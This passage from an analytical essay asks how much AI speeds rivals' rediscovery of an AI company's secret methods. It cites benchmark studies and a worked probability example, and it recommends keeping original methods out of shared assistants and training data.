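If only experimental compute limited rivals, a multiplier of 2.3 would raise their rate of discovery by about that factor. A rival rediscovering something only has to match a result, and TasteVal found that ability improving fastest. The margin by which the models' final results exceeded the experts' grew much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

AI may also make stolen lists of failures less valuable, because a rival that can predict which experiments will fail doesn't need to run them or steal the results. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of the 1,173 experiments, the best model closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

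These gains apply mainly to ideas that follow from published work. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on the concrete approaches, which a company would keep secret.

In the earlier example, half of a company's secrets were obvious and half were obscure. If AI made rivals five times as fast at finding the obvious ones and no faster at finding the obscure ones, an obvious secret's chance of lasting three months would fall from 62 to 9 percent. An obscure secret would still have a 90 percent chance of lasting a year.

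The evidence suggests that AI helps rivals rediscover the more obvious secrets faster, such as tuned settings and combinations of known techniques. Experiments have measured AI getting better at that work, while no company has shown that fewer of its people now know each method. There is little sign yet that AI helps rivals rediscover original methods, so the bigger risk for those is a leak through the company's own assistants and models. A company should therefore prioritize keeping its original methods out of shared assistants and training data over protecting settings such as learning rates.

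This could change quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that abilities useful for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. Epoch AI could repeat its test with each new model, using several methods published after that model's training data ends. If agents began to recover most of the gain instead of 15 percent, original secrets would be losing their protection too.

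Companies could run a more telling test on their own secrets by giving agents the public literature and the problem that a secret method solves, then timing how long the agents take to match the method. They would need a model that had never trained on their internal research, which is another reason to keep such research out of at least one capable model. If agents usually matched the secrets within weeks, stricter access rules would gain the company little. If agents kept failing while fewer and fewer people knew each method, automation would be making the secrets safer.
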